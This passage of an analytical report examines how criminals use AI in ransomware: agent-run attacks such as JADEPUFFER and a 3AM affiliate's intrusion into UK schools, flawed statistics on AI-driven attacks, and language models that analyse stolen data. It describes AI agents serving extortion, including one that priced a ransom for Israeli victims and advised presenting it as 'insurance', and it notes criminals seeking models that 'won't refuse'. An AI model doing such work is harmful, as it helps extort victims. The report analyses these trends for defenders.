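Clark's conclusion that ransomware no longer requires much skill might be true, but JADEPUFFER can't show it because nobody knows how skilled the operator was. The second attack suggests that the operator either was skilled or had good suppliers.

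### Newcomers and established groups

The lost key helps explain why large groups might hold back from fully automating their attacks. ZeroFox points out that Qilin, Akira and LockBit, three of the best-known ransomware groups, depend on victims believing that payment will get their files back. An agent that sometimes destroys the key would weaken that belief and damage the groups' brands, which Lyne and MacColl count among the reasons for ransomware's success. ZeroFox expects such groups to use AI for separate parts of an attack and to develop full agents privately until they are reliable.

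New criminal groups have less to lose. FunkSec, an inexperienced group that used AI to help write its ransomware, claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024 and asked for unusually small ransoms of around $10,000 on average. It handled its encryption keys so poorly that the security company Avast could release a free decryption tool.

ZeroFox thinks a shortage of people who can carry out every stage of an attack has been the main limit on the supply of ransomware. Agents could ease that shortage, so ZeroFox expects them to bring in new criminals rather than replace existing criminals' methods, which it considers more profitable and reliable for now. As with access, Lyne and MacColl's argument is stronger for established groups than for newcomers.

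There is little sign yet that criminals are automating their attacks. As of early August 2026, ZeroFox knew of no other group that had repeated JADEPUFFER's approach, and it expected wide adoption to take 12 to 18 months from the first case.

### The 3AM attack on British schools

In November 2026, after Lyne and MacColl's commentary, the security company Bitdefender described an attack on a group of UK schools by an affiliate of the ransomware brand 3AM, meaning a criminal who carries out attacks with its ransomware. According to Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, the attacker broke into one school's systems and then used ordinary Windows tools to connect them to other schools' networks.

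Baciu infers from the timing that a human and an AI agent shared the work. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite, though a person would normally take longer over a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, about as long as a person might need to read the results and decide what to do. The attacker also made a mistake with the schools' backup software that looks like a model relying on its training data instead of checking the manual.

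The inference is reasonable but less certain than the one about JADEPUFFER. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine, and Baciu acknowledges that a person may have been copying commands and results to and from a chatbot. In that case, AI would still have done skilled work during the attack, but with more human effort.

Lyne and MacColl can fairly cite the 3AM case as support, since the affiliate used AI to speed up a familiar kind of attack. But the case does not support the idea that criminals wait for profits to collapse before they use AI for more than office work, because nothing in Baciu's account suggests that this affiliate had run out of easier ways to make money. Still, one attacker doesn't establish a trend, and Bitdefender had not investigated a case like this before.

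### McArdle's forecast for 2027

Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, expects much faster change. He told a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026 that ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for a couple of years but that AI would transform it in 2027 (Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). His view of the recent past is close to MacColl's. Coker reports that criminals have mostly used AI for speed and efficiency and that the overall process hasn't changed, though some groups let chatbots handle the start of a negotiation.

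Brokers break into organisations and sell the access to ransomware groups. McArdle argues that this access will lose value if AI tools let attackers find and exploit weak systems themselves. He expects brokers to respond by selling higher privileges inside a victim's network, which are harder to get. Agents would then speed up the rest of the attack. He also expects more ransomware groups, with the largest taking over smaller ones for their technology or affiliates.

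This fits Lyne and MacColl's theory that criminals innovate when they lose income, as brokers would if the price of access fell. AI could create both the pressure and the means to change, even if defences did not improve. McArdle gave no probabilities, and TrendAI benefits if companies worry about AI attacks. But his forecast is useful because it can be checked. If he is right, the fall in the price of access should be visible on criminal markets in 2027.

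### "84% of ransomware attacks"

Two widely quoted figures seem to show that the change has already happened. The more recent one comes from CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), whose headline misreports a share of victims as a share of attacks. According to the article's first sentence, 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals used AI. An organisation attacked five times, once with AI, would count fully towards the 84%.

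The figure comes from the 2026 Ransomware Risk Report, which is almost certainly the annual study by Semperis (2026). Semperis sells security for login and identity systems, and it published its ransomware findings on the same day. The previous edition had the same name and surveyed nearly 1,500 organisations, according to Semperis' *2025 ransomware study reveals relentless cyberattacks global organizations* (2025).

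Surveys like this measure what victims believe. Most victims can't tell whether a criminal used a chatbot to write an email or fix a script. Bitdefender's specialists studied the timing of individual commands in the 3AM case and still couldn't be sure how the attacker had used AI. The *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), from Proofpoint, another security vendor, has the same weakness. It found that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, which would require them to know how the attack would have gone without it.

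The older figure has a worse problem. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, a 2025 working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues classified whole groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups. Eight such groups accounted for 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, including 815 by LockBit. The executive summary's claim that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks is based on this count.

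The list includes Black Basta, and under this method its members' mundane use of ChatGPT is enough for all of its attacks to count as AI-driven. The evidence for some other groups is even weaker. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, though both were self-spreading malware from 2017 that involved no AI.

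Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk management. After public criticism from security researchers in autumn 2025, MIT Sloan took the paper off its website for revision. Neither the 80% nor the 84% is a usable estimate of how many ransomware attacks depend on AI, and no good estimate exists.

### What models can do and what criminals do

Tests of AI models give better evidence, but about what the models can do rather than what criminals will do with them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs agents through realistic attack scenarios, and its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* reports that they are making "rapid progress". Claude Mythos's results in AISI's tests showed that an agent can manage several stages of an attack on a poorly defended network.

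The Institute's results don't measure how many criminals use such agents. Testers choose the target, set up the agent and stop when it reaches its goal. A criminal also needs a capable model that won't refuse, and has to get paid. JADEPUFFER's first attack would have counted as a success in many tests, since the agent reached the database and encrypted it. But it was close to worthless as a way of making money, because a victim who paid would have got nothing back.

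Criminals could also adopt these tools without anyone noticing, since a competent group has every reason to hide a tool that works. ZeroFox suggests watching for three signs: a packaged attack agent for sale on a reputable criminal forum, a lasting fall in the price of stolen access to AI models, and similar attacks by other groups. As of August 2026, it had seen only the second, and only in part. The 3AM attack is arguably a partial example of the third, because a human still chose the next step.

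## What AI does with stolen data

Criminals who steal a company's files still have to make money from them. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks on Britain more damaging, because attackers would be able to analyse stolen data faster and more effectively and use it to train AI models. The NCSC was as confident in this judgement as in its forecast of more attacks, which drew more notice.

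Exfiltration is the only row in the NCSC's 2024 table where all three classes of attacker get the same rating, "uplift", and novices get it without the qualifier "from low base". That makes sense, because having a model summarise documents takes no hacking skill. The size of the expected gain is less clear, because the accompanying text gives less capable states and most commercial suppliers only a "moderate" gain, one step below the table's rating.

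Nearly all the public evidence since then is about analysing data after a theft, though the NCSC also expected AI to help attackers choose what to copy.

### Did stolen data train better attack models?

The claim about training has much less support. A criminal with thousands of a company's emails could in principle train a model to write like its staff, but no public evidence shows that any have done so. They may not need to, since a commercial model can imitate someone's style from a few examples. By May 2025 the NCSC itself expected most groups to use or adapt existing models. States could be training such models in secret, but outsiders can't check.

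The Russian security company Positive Technologies claims in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *ИИ-вымогатели* (2026) that ransomware groups have begun building their own AI tools. A group called TITAN says it has a tool that sorts stolen documents by sensitivity, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim could pay. Members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussed something similar in chats that later leaked. These are the nearest examples to using stolen data to train a model for attacks, but both groups wanted AI to read the data, and neither mentioned using it for training.

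TITAN also says its tool can process up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. As plain text, that would be more than 100 billion words, far more than a language model on a gang's own servers could plausibly process in that time. Much of a stolen archive isn't text, so the tool may skip most of it, or TITAN may be exaggerating.

### More data than anyone can read

Lyne and MacColl explain in their RUSI commentary that criminals would want such a tool because ransomware groups have routinely used scripts to copy entire databases, but lacked the staff, knowledge and English to review them. According to *Leak Bazaar*, Harper's (2026) analysis for the security company Flare, a typical haul is full of system files, duplicates, outdated records and broken exports. Financial records copied out of business software such as SAP may be sensitive, but they are hard to use without a system that can restore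 and interpret them.

Lyne and MacColl think AI has the most scope to change ransomware in the short term through the use of stolen data, and this is where MacColl comes closest to the NCSC. Both expect AI to make stolen data more valuable to criminals. The NCSC forecast this in 2024 without saying how criminals would profit. Lyne and MacColl name two ways, better extortion and resale, but in August 2026 they found limited evidence that either was widespread. The two positions are compatible, because a technique can make some attacks much worse even if few groups use it.

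An engineer at Gazinformservice, another Russian security firm, gave Rossiyskaya Gazeta a similar account. She said AI hadn't radically simplified the difficult work of breaking into a network and staying there, but tools for sorting documents were cheap and easy to get.

### How FulcrumSec used a language model

Lyne and MacColl give FulcrumSec as an example of better extortion. The group steals data and threatens to publish it, without encrypting anything. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) re-creates a message in which the group explained to a victim how it had linked millions of customer records to individual people.

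The group started with a table of names, birth dates and addresses. Each row had a key that nearly every other table also used, so one query could connect a customer to bank details, identity documents and loan history. Some tables stored an identifying number only as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse, but so few numbers were possible that a computer could hash them all within minutes and look for matches. Other tables merely shifted each character by a fixed amount, a cipher known since ancient Rome.

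Criminals commonly set a ransom using market data about the victim from business directories. FulcrumSec could instead tell its victim exactly what it had taken and why that justified the price, so FulcrumSec had little reason to compromise.

GuidePoint inferred that a language model had done the analysis because the work seemed beyond FulcrumSec's usual ability and too complex for the time available, and the English was unusually clear. The English is weak evidence, because GuidePoint also notes that FulcrumSec sometimes uses British spelling and may include English speakers. FulcrumSec told the victim that the shared key made the linking "trivial", though it had an interest in making the victim look careless.

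FulcrumSec's own statements are more direct evidence. Uren (2026) reports in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* that the group demanded $25 million from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk after stealing, by its own account, 1.3 terabytes of data. It told the website DataBreaches that it had used a team of AI agents to study the private AI models it had stolen from the company. After an attack on the technology company Avnet in October 2025, it claimed to have used ChatGPT to summarise Avnet's data and charged the cost to an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet. Criminals often exaggerate, but these claims fit what GuidePoint saw. The Avnet case also falls within the two years that the NCSC's forecast covered, unlike most of the later cases.

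FulcrumSec's approach doesn't support the NCSC's idea that AI would help attackers choose what to steal. According to GuidePoint, FulcrumSec prefers to download whole databases and sort them later.

The group was still active at the end of August 2026, when it claimed to have 86 gigabytes of customer data from Manchester Airports Group, including nearly 200,000 records about future travel (Waqas (2026), in *FulcrumSec Hackers Claim Manchester Airports Group Data Breach*). RansomLook, a site that tracks extortion groups, had counted 27 posts by the group by 1 September (*Fulcrumsec*).

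### Legal threats and bargaining advice

AI can also put pressure on victims without analysing the stolen data closely. The ransomware group DragonForce tells victims that it has lawyers on its staff. GuidePoint Security thinks these "lawyers" are a language model, whose claims about the victim's legal risk only need to sound plausible.

In July, lawyers at the firm Kennedys described a related tactic in *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims* (Snape, 2026). Established groups had begun sending victims AI-generated reports on the stolen data and the penalties it might bring. One report gave the maximum fines and ignored the type of data and the mitigating factors that regulators consider. Such a report might be based on guesses about what data that kind of company usually holds. Kennedys had seen the tactic only in the previous couple of months and said it was not yet widespread.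 It can backfire on the criminals, because investigators can learn where to look from any folders they name.

The most detailed case came in November 2026. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company and asked an AI agent how much the company could afford to pay. The agent suggested about $500,000 and helped write the demand. The company's negotiator replied that experts put the usual cost of such an attack at $60,000 to $80,000. The hackers gave this reply to the agent, which interpreted it as willingness to bargain and advised them to present the ransom as "insurance". Gambit Security, which uncovered the case, called it unusual. There is no report that the company paid.

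Here the agent helped with both pricing and bargaining, which goes further than the faster analysis the NCSC forecast in 2024. The hackers still decided what to ask it and whether to follow its advice.

### Do victims pay more?

Nobody has publicly compared payments with and without AI in the negotiation. Uren writes that FulcrumSec and DragonForce sometimes get paid, but that a falling share of victims pay when criminals only threaten to publish data. That gives such groups a reason to look for more leverage, which fits Lyne and MacColl's argument that criminals innovate to protect their profits. Uren contrasts FulcrumSec with a campaign linked to the INC and Lynx groups, which used AI to break into more organisations to make up for less frequent payments.

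GuidePoint's figures for Qilin, one of the largest ransomware groups, show the same pressure. Qilin listed 326 victims in the first half of 2025, and GuidePoint identified 65 payments to the group. In the first half of 2026, Qilin listed 659 victims and GuidePoint identified 43 payments. Identified payments fell from about 20 per 100 listed victims to fewer than 7, though the average payment rose from $413,000 to $463,000. GuidePoint thinks victims now pay mainly when they have lost their backups and have no other way to recover, which better analysis of stolen files doesn't change. It doesn't attribute the higher average to AI.

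Lyne and MacColl turn to stolen data because they think criminals already have all the access they need. The same GuidePoint report reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the decline of Akira, another large group, whose identified income fell from over $42 million in the first half of 2025 to $8.7 million a year later. Akira had earned much of the 2025 money by exploiting one flaw in SonicWall network devices on a large scale, and it found no equivalent in 2026. GuidePoint therefore concludes that access determines how much ransomware groups collect in the short term. For Akira at least, another flaw like SonicWall's would probably be worth more than an AI that reads files.

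### Leak Bazaar

The second way to profit that Lyne and MacColl describe is selling stolen data to others, a practice that predates AI. Rapid7's *From Extortion to E-commerce* (2025) traces it to the REvil group, which began auctioning victims' data in 2020. Leak Bazaar added a promise to sort the data before selling it.

A user called Snow advertised the service on a Russian-language criminal forum on 25 March 2026. Harper writes that software would remove system files, analyse text with machine learning and convert databases into spreadsheets, and human analysts would check the results. Snow would sell the data by category, such as unpublished financial results for traders or research for competitors. The thief would keep 70% and the platform 30%. Buyers could pay full price for exclusive use or half price for data that stayed on sale, so a thief would earn more from non-exclusive sales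 if at least three buyers paid. Snow also offered to advise criminals during ransom negotiations.

Lyne and MacColl worry about the huge stock of data that ransomware groups have built up. When police disrupted the LockBit group in 2024, they found that it had kept victims' data even after those victims had paid. But Leak Bazaar wanted only unpublished data, and groups usually publish the files of victims who refuse to pay, so much of the old stock would not have qualified. The victims most at risk may have been those who had paid, because their data had been kept but not published. Stolen data can also lose value with age, since a trader has no use for financial results that the company has since announced.

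The amounts were small. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* lists nine victims with sums between $7,000 and $100,000. If these were asking prices and each dataset sold once, the total would be $307,000, less than the average payment to Qilin. The thieves' share would be about $215,000.

The market seems to have stalled quickly. ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar* showed no new victims after 10 May 2026, and the site was offline when the tracker last checked it on 22 August. A second tracker, SOCRadar's *leak bazaar*, has listings only from April and May. Snow may have moved to a new address or begun selling privately, which trackers could miss. When Lyne and MacColl wrote that platforms like this could create a significant secondary market if they proved sustainable, trackers had recorded nothing new on this one for about three months.

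### Has MacColl changed his mind?

MacColl was more doubtful when Leak Bazaar first appeared. In The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*, he said he didn't see "huge criminal monetization risks from personal data". He added that attackers preferred corporate data they could use for extortion or to get into other systems. In his view, they worked by volume, and a group that succeeded 20% of the time could still make tens of millions of dollars, so it didn't fit their model to "spend time analyzing individual datasets in depth".

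Leak Bazaar's listings support his point about personal data. One offered records on 167,303 patients, including 124,761 US Social Security numbers and many sensitive diagnoses. WatchGuard's figure for the only healthcare victim is $50,000, or about 30 cents per patient, and its highest figure is $100,000, for a space company.

The August commentary is compatible with most of this. FulcrumSec used personal records as leverage against a company, which is different from selling them or extorting the people they describe. MacColl's objection about time also assumed that people would read the stolen data. If a model can read it quickly, a group can attack many victims and still examine each dataset, so his conclusion could change even if his reasoning is sound.

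The emphasis did change on resale. MacColl had told The Record that he could see a significant market developing only if criminals' current ways of making money began to fail. In August he and Lyne named resale as one of two specific areas of risk, though they still thought proven methods were more profitable. Lyne's views may explain some of the difference. He was by then head of economic and cybercrime at London's Metropolitan Police, and had told The Record that he had always thought a business in stolen data possible and that "it feels like it's coming", but he doubted it would take over.

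Outsiders can at least observe whether MacColl's condition is met. Qilin's falling yield is a sign of strain, but the group still collected $19.9 million in identified payments in six months, so its current way of making money has hardly failed.
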